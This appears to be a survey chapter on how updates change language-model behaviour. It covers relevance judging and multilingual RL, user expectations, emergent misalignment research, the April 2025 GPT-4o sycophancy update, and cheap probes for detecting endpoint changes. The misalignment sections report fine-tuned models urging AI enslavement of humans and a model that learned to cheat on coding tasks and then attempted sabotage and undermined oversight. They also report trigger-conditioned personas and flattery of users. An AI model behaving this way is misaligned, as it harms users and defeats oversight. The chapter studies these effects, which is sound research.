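An update can affect two tasks differently even when they cover the same subject. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama judge how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. With one prompt, the model graded the passage directly. With the other, it judged how well the passage answered a list of questions, and the grade was derived from that. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, agreement with the human grades on one set of queries fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with the direct prompt and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with the question-based one.

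The study covers 17 updates from one model version to the next, with results for two sets of queries and two prompts. With either prompt, results on the two query sets moved in the same direction in 16 of the 17 updates. On the same queries, results from the two prompts moved in the same direction in only 10 updates for one set and 12 for the other. Nine or ten would be expected even if the prompts' results were unrelated, because most of the changes were increases. So a change reliably carried over to new queries of the same kind, but hardly at all to a different prompt.

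From version 3.1 to 3.5, Gemini Flash Lite's average score under the direct prompt also rose on both sets of queries, but the newer version was wrong on 5.7% of the cases that the older one had judged correctly. When Yu and colleagues repeated the tests three times on the Gemini Flash models, the averages barely moved, though individual judgements could still have varied between runs.

Successive updates in one model family don't necessarily change scores in the same direction either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used models to grade essays. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Sonnet's score rose by 0.03 to 0.06 when version 4.5 replaced version 4, then fell by 0.09 to 0.13 with version 4.6. The models ran behind a provider's endpoint, so the serving system may have contributed to these changes.

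### English up, Indic languages down

The sharpest divergence was in a larger model that handles English and eight Indian languages. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to improve it at mathematics, structured output, office tools and multiple-choice questions. They then tested it on XQuAD, where each answer is a phrase from a supplied passage and the F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and that phrase. The English score rose from 67.15 to 78.86, while the score on the Indian languages fell from 36.51 to 17.19.

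The model got worse at finding phrases in Indic-language passages, but neither the language nor the type of task alone explains the loss. It improved by 21.8 points on a multiple-choice knowledge test in Indic languages, and it also got better at finding phrases in English passages. Raj and colleagues suggest, as an idea to test, that English-heavy training helps on many tasks in English, but in other languages mainly on tasks that resemble the training.

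Another part of the explanation may be that the model stopped answering in the right language. The share of its XQuAD-Indic answers written in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, although such measurements varied between rounds of testing. Using a grader that allowed for extra prose barely changed the score, but a correct answer in English would presumably still not match a Hindi phrase.

The largest gain, 36 points on a set of competition problems called MATH, is open to similar doubt. The grader looked for an answer inside a box, and the updated model boxed its answer 91.6% of the time, up from 55.2%. Its accuracy on boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. About 95% of the gain was therefore associated with boxing more answers, though nobody regraded the unboxed ones to see how many were right.

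On the 17 benchmarks that the paper compares most closely, 13 scores rose and 4 fell. The average change was a gain of 11 points, with a standard deviation of about 15. These figures are rough because the benchmarks use different scales, but the spread between tasks was at least as large as the average change. A second version of the model, trained with extra Indic material, had nearly the same overall average as the first, but it scored 21.7 points higher at following instructions in Hindi and about 13 points lower at programming.

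Each version came from a single training run, and the paper gives no error bars for the individual benchmarks. A 31-point gap between two halves of one test is very unlikely to be sampling error, but another run of the same training might have hurt a different ability.

### What people expect from one success or failure

Most people who use a model see it succeed or fail at one task and guess how it will do at the next, without ever seeing its benchmark scores. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses on questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw whether a model had answered a different question correctly, and could then revise the estimate.

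For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change what people expected on the other. For example, a right answer about a television comedy didn't affect their expectations about arithmetic. When people did revise their expectations, the revisions followed a pattern that a small language model could learn to predict from the text of the questions. It predicted that people would revise more often after errors, with an average probability of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. This can be reasonable, because an error is more informative than a right answer if a model is usually right. But a user who sees one failure after an update is likely to expect others.

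These expectations are more accurate for people than for models. After participants saw Llama 2 correctly work out where the players on a football team had ended up, they were more confident that it would solve another problem of the same kind, but it got that one wrong. They also expected a model that could identify Hume's view of morality to recognise an obviously immoral act, but it did not. In a small follow-up on chemistry and logic questions, participants predicted other people's answers better than models' answers. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites a related experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, which found that people assume a task is hard for a language model if it is hard for a human.

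Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable model can give worse results if people trust it on tasks it can't do. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another does arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all of mathematics, and end up with more wrong answers than someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic.

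The study tested for this effect in eight models by simulating users who rely on a model only when they are confident enough in it. GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) when the simulated users needed 50% confidence, but the worst (0.379) when they needed 99%. The reversal is small, since the best model at 99%, the much weaker Alpaca, scored only 0.392. The result also depends on predictions of what users would believe and on models from 2023, and people may have become better at judging what models can do since then.

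More recent work finds that people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy still carry over between tasks with little in common. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with its accuracy fixed for each task. People who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as the evidence warranted.

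Biswas and colleagues treat judging a model afresh on each task as the rational approach. That seems too strict for someone meeting an unfamiliar model, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Generalizing from one task to others is harder to defend when a familiar model gets worse at one task after an update, because correlations across different models are weak evidence of what else has gotten worse in this one.

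## When does narrow training change behaviour everywhere?

Changes in a model's behaviour, such as how honest or safe its answers are, can spread further than changes in its ability. In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model to do one bad thing had led it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" roughly means at odds with human values.

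Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment and several follow-ups in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests and answers. Each answer contained only code, with a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. It also asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband.

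To measure this, the researchers asked each model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. According to the paper's supplement, they dropped answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did.

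They also trained three kinds of comparison model. They trained the first on secure code written for the same requests, and the second on the insecure code, but with prompts in which users asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. They trained the third to comply with harmful requests. None became broadly misaligned in the same way. Because the second kind was trained on the same insecure code as the misaligned models, Betley and colleagues suggested that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content.

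### How large the effect is

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave across everything people ask. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a wider set of 44 prompts from the original project, with a stricter grader and newly generated insecure code. Their model scored 17.7%. But they also chose prompts that might draw out bad behaviour, such as requests for quick money, and included no routine office work.

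The measured rate of misalignment also depends on how answers are graded. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-off rules, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A difference of a few percentage points between two papers may therefore come entirely from the grading.

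Some training datasets cause much more misalignment than others. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. In the four fields they break down in detail, the misalignment score was between 56% and 71%, compared with 20% for insecure code. Correct advice in the same fields did not cause misalignment. A model can also become misaligned without seeing bad answers written by someone else. This happened to o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward its own inaccurate answers.

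Among OpenAI's models, stronger ones are more susceptible. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for GPT-4o-mini. But Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size when they trained eight open models on 13 datasets. They tested eight behaviours, including deception, flattery and dangerous advice, on 3,202 items. For each behaviour they calculated

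$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}},$$

where $r$ is the rate of the behaviour, so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now always misbehaves. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

The results for Ministral and Qwen3.8, the two extremes, are hard to interpret. Ministral lost almost seven points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the training method, which adjusts small added components instead of all the weights, may have had little effect on it. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of zero on the original eight questions, although this kind of training first produced the effect.

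Two remedies looked promising at first. Wang and colleagues mixed correct answers into the training data and found that misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code, or 25% of the health advice, was bad. They also took the model that scored 17.7% and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its score to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

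### Misalignment that needs a cue

Those scores came from general questions with no reference to code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated both remedies in *Conditional misalignment*, then added a cue from the training data to the questions. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish, and the cue was a mention of fishing or the sea.

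| Training | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, questions with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |

Mixing in harmless data hid most of the misalignment from the standard test without removing it. Training on harmless data afterwards worked much better. The 0.41% of answers that were misaligned amounts to about ten in 2,400, mostly on two of the eight questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

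A general test can easily miss a shift of this kind. If one test prompt in a hundred asks for a Python string, that format will add only about 0.2 percentage points to the average misalignment rate of the first model in the table. But a programmer who always uses the format would get misaligned answers to more than a fifth of such questions.

The cue need not resemble anything harmful. Developers sometimes use inoculation prompting, which adds a line to the training prompts to make the bad behaviour look requested, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on GPT-4.1 with a dataset that hinted at Adolf Hitler's biography. Without the added line, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the dataset's special format. With the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in training, seven of ten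 models did so at most 1% of the time. But when the researchers added that line to the test prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. The rate was also substantial when the test prompt gave the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters.

Reinforcement learning at Anthropic had a similar effect. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes the company's report that a model which learned to cheat on real coding exercises went on to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users. After safety training with ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but not on agentic tasks, in which a model acts through tools. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on their 44 prompts but became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight.

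### A character or a rule?

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters, or personas, from its pre-training text, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it. That character also behaves badly in other ways, so the model does too.

The argument turns on what the training data can distinguish. Compare a narrow rule, "write insecure code and otherwise carry on as before", with a broad one, "be someone who harms users". If training worked like Bayesian inference, which it does only loosely, the odds between them after training would be

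$$\frac{P(\text{broad} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{narrow} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{broad})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{narrow})} \times \frac{P(\text{broad})}{P(\text{narrow})}.$$

A dataset made up only of coding requests has no examples of how to behave on other subjects. If both rules predict the insecure code equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the outcome depends on which rule was simpler or more available to the model beforehand. A familiar character may well be simpler than an assistant that is helpful except when it writes code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They varied the learning schedule to look for a narrower solution, but found no strong case of a model that fitted the training data as well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

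The same reasoning may explain why mixing in harmless chats produces conditional misalignment. The chats are evidence against a character who is malicious everywhere, but not against one who appears only when the prompt looks like a coding task. Dubiński and colleagues call such characters "conditional personas". Including them makes the theory harder to refute, because it can now accommodate both broad and narrow results.

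The written reasoning of the o3-mini models also supports the persona theory. After training that rewarded bad answers, some described themselves as having a "bad boy persona", which the original model did not. Wang and colleagues also found internal directions linked to such characters. The theory fits how easily the models were repaired, since training on either secure code or correct health advice could restore the usual assistant. Betley and colleagues showed that the effect doesn't depend on the usual assistant training, because a model that had only been pre-trained also became misaligned.

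The comparison that first suggested intent matters now looks less conclusive. Dubiński and colleagues retested models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. GPT-4.1 was almost never misaligned on ordinary questions, as before, but it was misaligned 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. For GPT-4o, that rate was only 0.3%. An innocent explanation in the training prompts evidently doesn't always prevent the model from learning misaligned behaviour.

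A single evil character is also a poor explanation for the differences between models. In the OpenAI experiments, models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful recommendations. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that several personas are involved, but none of the internal directions they examined reproduced any model's full pattern of behaviour.

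Gupta and colleagues raise a different possibility, that fine-tuning simply erodes the model's earlier training. The models trained on correct advice don't rule this out, even though they saw just as many examples, because GPT-4o had written that advice itself, and training a model on answers it would have given anyway barely changes its weights. Harmless but unusual data provide a better test. When Gupta and colleagues trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. When they trained it on scatological answers, 4.5% did. Erosion could therefore explain a result of a few per cent. It is a less likely explanation for the 56% to 71% found after training on bad advice, though the experiments used different models and graders.

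Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unsettled because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data but have not compared them directly.

### The flattering update of April 2025

A model's behaviour can also change broadly without any deliberately bad data. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

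The fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. As with the insecure-code training, the behaviour that changed was not one evaluators had set out to measure, although the training in this case was not narrow.

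Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on a release specifically tracked flattery. The company had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the training had also rewarded.

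Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", but the company released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. A person chatting freely with a model can notice a change that nobody wrote a test for. Still, OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have had similar misgivings about updates that turned out well, so it's hard to know how much weight one such remark deserves. The remark could have justified a quick test of the suspected behaviour, with the old and new versions answering the same prompts.

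### Comparing with a harmless twin

To tell whether narrow training has changed a model's wider behaviour, an evaluator needs to know what harmless training of the same size would have done. Domingues and colleagues train a matched control for 12 of their 13 datasets. The control starts from the same model and uses the same prompts, settings and random seed, but learns from good answers. They then ask both models the same questions, excluding any that overlap with the training subject. If a model was trained to write insecure code, for instance, its response to a request for malware can't show whether it has changed more broadly.

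The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so neither the test questions nor ordinary fine-tuning explains the results. If an evaluator suspects erosion, a second control trained on harmless but odd answers would help. Suppose the suspect model gives misaligned answers 8% of the time, the ordinary control 0%, and the control trained on odd answers 5%. Then only three of the eight percentage points clearly depend on the harmful content.

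The evaluator should calculate the difference from the control for each prompt and report the spread as well as the average. Suppose both models answer each of eight prompts unrelated to the training 100 times. The control is never misaligned, and the suspect model is misaligned in 20% of its answers overall. If its rate is about 20% on every prompt, the average has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. If its rate is 80% on two prompts and zero on the other six, the average has a standard error of about 13 points as an estimate for unrelated prompts in general, nearly all of it due to which prompts were chosen.

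Real results often look more like the second case. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B's average shift was only 0.079, but its shift was 0.425 on deception and averaged about 0.02 on the other seven behaviours. (Models scored between 46% and 70% on the deception items before training, so 0.425 means a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.) Similarly, the overall score of Kaplan's model trained on harmful medical advice did not change, but its score on questions about its own interests clearly declined.

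The eight behaviours still vary together to some extent. Across all 104 combinations of model and dataset, the misalignment rate on the original eight questions accounts for about 60% of the variation in the behaviours. Some of that 60% comes from pooling very susceptible models with resistant ones, much as pooling old and new models inflates the correlations between benchmarks. But among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

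One suspect model and one control are also a small sample, because the same training can produce models that behave differently. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with different random seeds, a test prompt that said "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought out the persona in 0% of answers from some models and 90% from others. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so their error bars leave out this variation. Several training runs of each kind would show whether a difference comes from the dataset or from one unusual run.

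Customers who test a deployed model usually don't have its training data or weights. They can compare it with the previous version to see whether its behaviour has changed, but this doesn't show which part of the update caused the change. A developer can test this by retraining the previous version without the suspect data or reward. OpenAI had already tested many of the adjustments in its April update separately, so it would have learned more by comparing the full update with the same update minus the thumbs-up reward, on prompts that invite flattery.

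## What can a very cheap probe detect?

A customer can compare a model with its previous version only after finding out that the model has changed. Running a benchmark several times a day would reveal many changes but soon becomes expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's own probe costs cents per year. Like similar probes, it sends simple prompts and doesn't grade the answers, because it checks only whether the endpoint still responds as before.

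### A test for any difference at all

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the endpoint picks one. These probes test the null hypothesis that the endpoint's output distribution has not changed, so that every possible answer to a prompt is as likely now as it was on the earlier date. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) frames the problem this way. This hypothesis is much stricter than equal accuracy, because a model's outputs can change while its accuracy stays the same.

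A permutation test can check this hypothesis without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Suppose an evaluator measures some property of the answers three times on each date and gets 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, then 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5. The averages differ by 0.4. If nothing has changed, all 20 ways to divide the six measurements into two groups of three are equally likely. Only the actual division and the same division with the dates swapped give a difference as large as 0.4, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With ten measurements on each date, there are 184,756 divisions, and the p-value can be as low as 0.00001.

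### One token and its probabilities

Some endpoints return the log probabilities of the leading candidates along with the chosen token. Log Probability Tracking uses these numbers. The evaluator sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output and records the log probabilities, usually for the top 5 to 20 tokens. After repeating this, say ten times on each date, the evaluator calculates

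$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{\,\text{old}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{new}}\right|,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the average log probability of token $i$ on one date and $n$ is the number of different tokens that appeared in any list. If a token is missing from one list, the evaluator uses the lowest value in that list, since the true value can't be higher. A permutation test then shuffles the requests between the two dates to see how often chance would produce so large an $S$.

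Log probabilities vary even when nobody has changed anything, so a test can't simply check whether they are identical. They vary because of the same rounding that makes answers vary at temperature zero, which depends on the hardware and on how many users' requests the server processes together. When Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, the log probabilities fluctuated around steady averages. The random choice of the next word doesn't add to this variation, because the model calculates the probabilities first.

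The TinyChange benchmark measures the sensitivity of Log Probability Tracking and other tests. It makes 58 altered copies of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. A test's score is the probability that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a higher test statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. On five open models, Log Probability Tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test that used accuracy on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' method.

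The first two scores have overlapping intervals, but Log Probability Tracking was better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the loss of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions reliably detected a loss only when it reached one in 16. It could also detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single conversation. It had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added components. In one model, a LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as an ordinary step.

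The paper puts the yearly cost at $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. These figures are based on GPT-4.1's prices and, judging by the token counts, cover one answer to each prompt per hour. At that rate, collecting ten new answers takes ten hours, while collecting all ten every hour would cost about $1.40 a year. Longer prompts would cost more and help very little, since a 33-token prompt did only about one percentage point better than "x".

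Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints from ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They counted only shifts that were large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual variation, so they would have missed smaller changes. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open models, whose users might have expected the published weights to stay fixed. No company confirmed a specific change. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

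### Prompts on the border

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many companies, only 23% of the endpoints that responded did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the text of the answers. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely.

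Suppose that only two tokens matter and that the first leads by $\delta$ in the model's internal scoring. At temperature $T$, the endpoint picks the first token with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}.$$

If a small change in the weights raises one answer's logit lead over another from 0 to 0.01, the probability of sampling that answer at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 50.25%. An evaluator would need about 310,000 answers to detect that reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, the same change raises the probability from 50% to 99.995%. Ten identical answers in a row would be strong evidence of a change, because an exact tie would produce them only 0.2% of the time.

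A low temperature helps only near a tie. If the lead had gone from 1 to 1.01, the endpoint would have picked the first token almost every time, both before and after the change. In this two-token case, one answer carries $p(1-p)/T^2$ of information about $\delta$. With an exact tie this equals $1/(4T^2)$, which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one token has any lead, $p(1-p)$ shrinks faster than $T^2$, so the information falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for language models.

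Exact ties between scores should almost never occur, but models store numbers with limited precision, which can round two close scores to the same value. Variation from batch to batch can also change which of two close scores is higher. Border inputs are therefore fairly easy to find. The evaluator sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get different answers. The evaluator then samples five border inputs 50 times each for reference. After that, a check needs only three new answers to each input.

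The check uses five prompts because three answers to a single exactly tied prompt agree a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. If all five prompts are exact ties, the three answers agree on every prompt in only about one check in 1,000.

On a larger version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT scored 0.90 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. Gao and colleagues' method scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT scored 0.87.

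In a search of 131 commercial endpoints, researchers found at least one border input for 73% to 78% of them, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they paid for reasoning tokens. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see its first token. An earlier search found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's own service but none through Amazon's in nearly 15,000 requests. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for another model, so after a real change the evaluator usually has to search again.

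The researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. In January 2026, the company began to answer requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with Ministral-3-14B, which has twice as many parameters. It had announced the switch, but customers who didn't read the changelog would have had no warning.

Eight changes in that time amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The two studies used different endpoints and counted changes differently, so this doesn't show that changes have become more common. But an evaluator can use the two rates as a rough starting point and expect a detectable change in about 2% to 5% of weeks. Most of these changes may not have affected performance, so changes that matter are probably less common.

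### Longer answers and larger samples

Gao and colleagues compare passages of text instead of single tokens. In their main experiments they took 25 snippets from Wikipedia, asked the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens and collected about ten continuations per snippet from each source. They then calculated a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \bar k_{\text{old,old}} + \bar k_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar k_{\text{old,new}},$$

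where $\bar k$ is the average similarity between two continuations of the same snippet, based on the number of positions at which they have the same token. If the distribution has changed, the old continuations will usually resemble each other more than they resemble the new ones.

With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77% against changes such as lower numerical precision and watermarking. The researchers compared 31 commercial Llama endpoints with Meta's published weights and found that 11 differed. At that false-alarm rate, chance alone would flag one or two. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The method is less sensitive than the one-token probes, but it lets evaluators use prompts from their own work and compare long answers.

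For open models, an evaluator can also use a local copy as the reference. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that ranks the endpoint's answer to each prompt against answers from the local copy, typically 100 per prompt.

An even simpler approach is to measure ordinary features of the text, such as its length or emotional tone. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) generated thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets with two OpenAI models. They tested whether they could detect a shift in the proportion written by each model, as might happen if one gradually replaced the other. Using word counts from 11,000 texts, they detected a shift of three percentage points 97% of the time but never detected a shift of two. The sets of texts they compared seem to have overlapped heavily, which reduces random variation, so an evaluator who generated new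 texts on each date would probably need more of them.

Dima and colleagues also detected a hidden instruction. They told Llama 3 70B to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" and had it write 3,000 book reviews. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42. A similar instruction about being the brightest and happiest also lowered the average, to 0.48, so someone who saw only the lower scores could easily have misjudged what that instruction said.

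*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that compares "fingerprints" of an endpoint every few hours. Each fingerprint takes 800 short requests, typically within ten minutes. The system converts the first token of each answer into a list of numbers so that it can compare the answers from two fingerprints. Every endpoint gets the same prompts, so the system has no search for border inputs to repeat after a change.

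In controlled tests, Stability Monitor caught a change of model, of version, of serving software and of numerical precision at the next fingerprint, with no false alarms. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints. (Combining evidence from repeated checks without causing false alarms takes special methods, which the next section covers.)

| Method | Access needed | Answers per check | Smallest change detected |
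|---|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | Log probabilities | 10 | One step of fine-tuning |
| B3IT | Text | 15, after a search for prompts | One step of fine-tuning, slightly less reliably |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | About 250 | 42 steps of fine-tuning, more than half the time |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 | Temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, after 18 checks |
| Word counts | Text | 11,000 | A three-point shift in the mix of two models |

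The last column shows the smallest change that each group of researchers tried and detected, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

### Why an alarm doesn't identify the affected tasks

A one-token probe can be so sensitive because ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly all of a model's weights. Training on either medical questions or poetry will slightly alter the model's output after the letter "x". For the same reason, the probe can't distinguish between the two kinds of training.

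Gao and colleagues demonstrated this with longer answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on computer code and tested it on the Wikipedia snippets, which are unrelated to code. After 42 training steps, their test detected the change more than half the time. This result doesn't show that the update was aimed at encyclopedic writing or that the model had become worse at it.

The confirmed and suspected changes at real endpoints also varied widely. In December 2025, Stability Monitor reported a change at a company called Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Log Probability Tracking flagged an endpoint at another company, Chutes, where the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software turned tokens into text. B3IT flagged the replacement of Mistral-7B with a much larger model. That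 replacement probably affected performance on most tasks, while the other two changes may not have affected performance on any.

The size of the measured difference is only a rough guide. Replacing a model usually changes its outputs more than lowering its numerical precision does, but outputs can change a lot while accuracy stays about the same, as happened with GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions in 2023. $S$ averages absolute differences, so it doesn't show the direction of a change. Even a signed change in the tokens that follow "x" would not show whether the model had got better at physics.

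Suppose that half of all detectable changes at an endpoint don't affect performance, 40% affect one of five slices and 10% affect all five. If a perfect probe gives an alarm, the probability that performance on one particular slice, such as physics, has changed is $0.4/5 + 0.1$, or 18%. That is much higher than on an ordinary day, which is a good reason to test physics. But a change to one slice is four times as likely as a change to all five, just as it was before the alarm.

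A probe can concentrate on one kind of behaviour. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a model picks each available tool in a fixed set of situations, and Leshin and colleagues suggest fingerprints for particular subjects. An alarm from such a probe shows that the behaviour has changed, but not that the change is confined to it. Training on code changed the results on the Wikipedia snippets, so an update aimed at programming might well change the results on a fingerprint made of legal questions.

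Gao and colleagues' framework can also measure changes in accuracy directly if the evaluator scores whether each answer is correct instead of how similar two answers are. The test then loses much of its sensitivity, because most small changes in wording don't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Since a test for changes that matter costs more than one that detects almost any change, it makes sense to run the costlier test only when the cheap one detects something, as Chauvin and colleagues recommend. Chauvin adds in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that small changes are acceptable if companies disclose them, since users can then check their own tasks.

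### When there is no alarm

If a sensitive probe finds nothing, the weights on the servers it reached have probably not changed. This is useful evidence when users complain, provided the probe could have detected the suspected cause. In the earlier weekly example, a ten-point fall on one slice meant a 59% chance that the slice had really changed. That chance drops to 12% if a probe that would catch 90% of such changes finds nothing, but only to 42% if the probe would catch half of them.

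None of the six faults Anthropic described in its accounts of 2025 and 2026 involved a change to the model's weights. This is a problem for Chauvin and colleagues' argument that nearly all realistic changes to an endpoint involve the weights and should show up in the first token. The three faults in Claude Code did not affect the API, so no probe of the API could have found them. The routing error of August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. At that rate, a B3IT check of 15 requests would have had about an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once.

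Other faults could leave a one-token answer unchanged. A company might make replies shorter by encouraging the model to stop earlier, or a fault might appear only after thousands of words of input. A filter for dangerous biology questions won't react to the prompt "x". Many endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than just above it, for reasons that Chauvin and colleagues could not establish, so B3IT at temperature zero may miss a fault in how the endpoint chooses words for ordinary users. A dishonest company could recognise the probes and send them to the old model, although a customer who used different prompts might notice the inconsistency.

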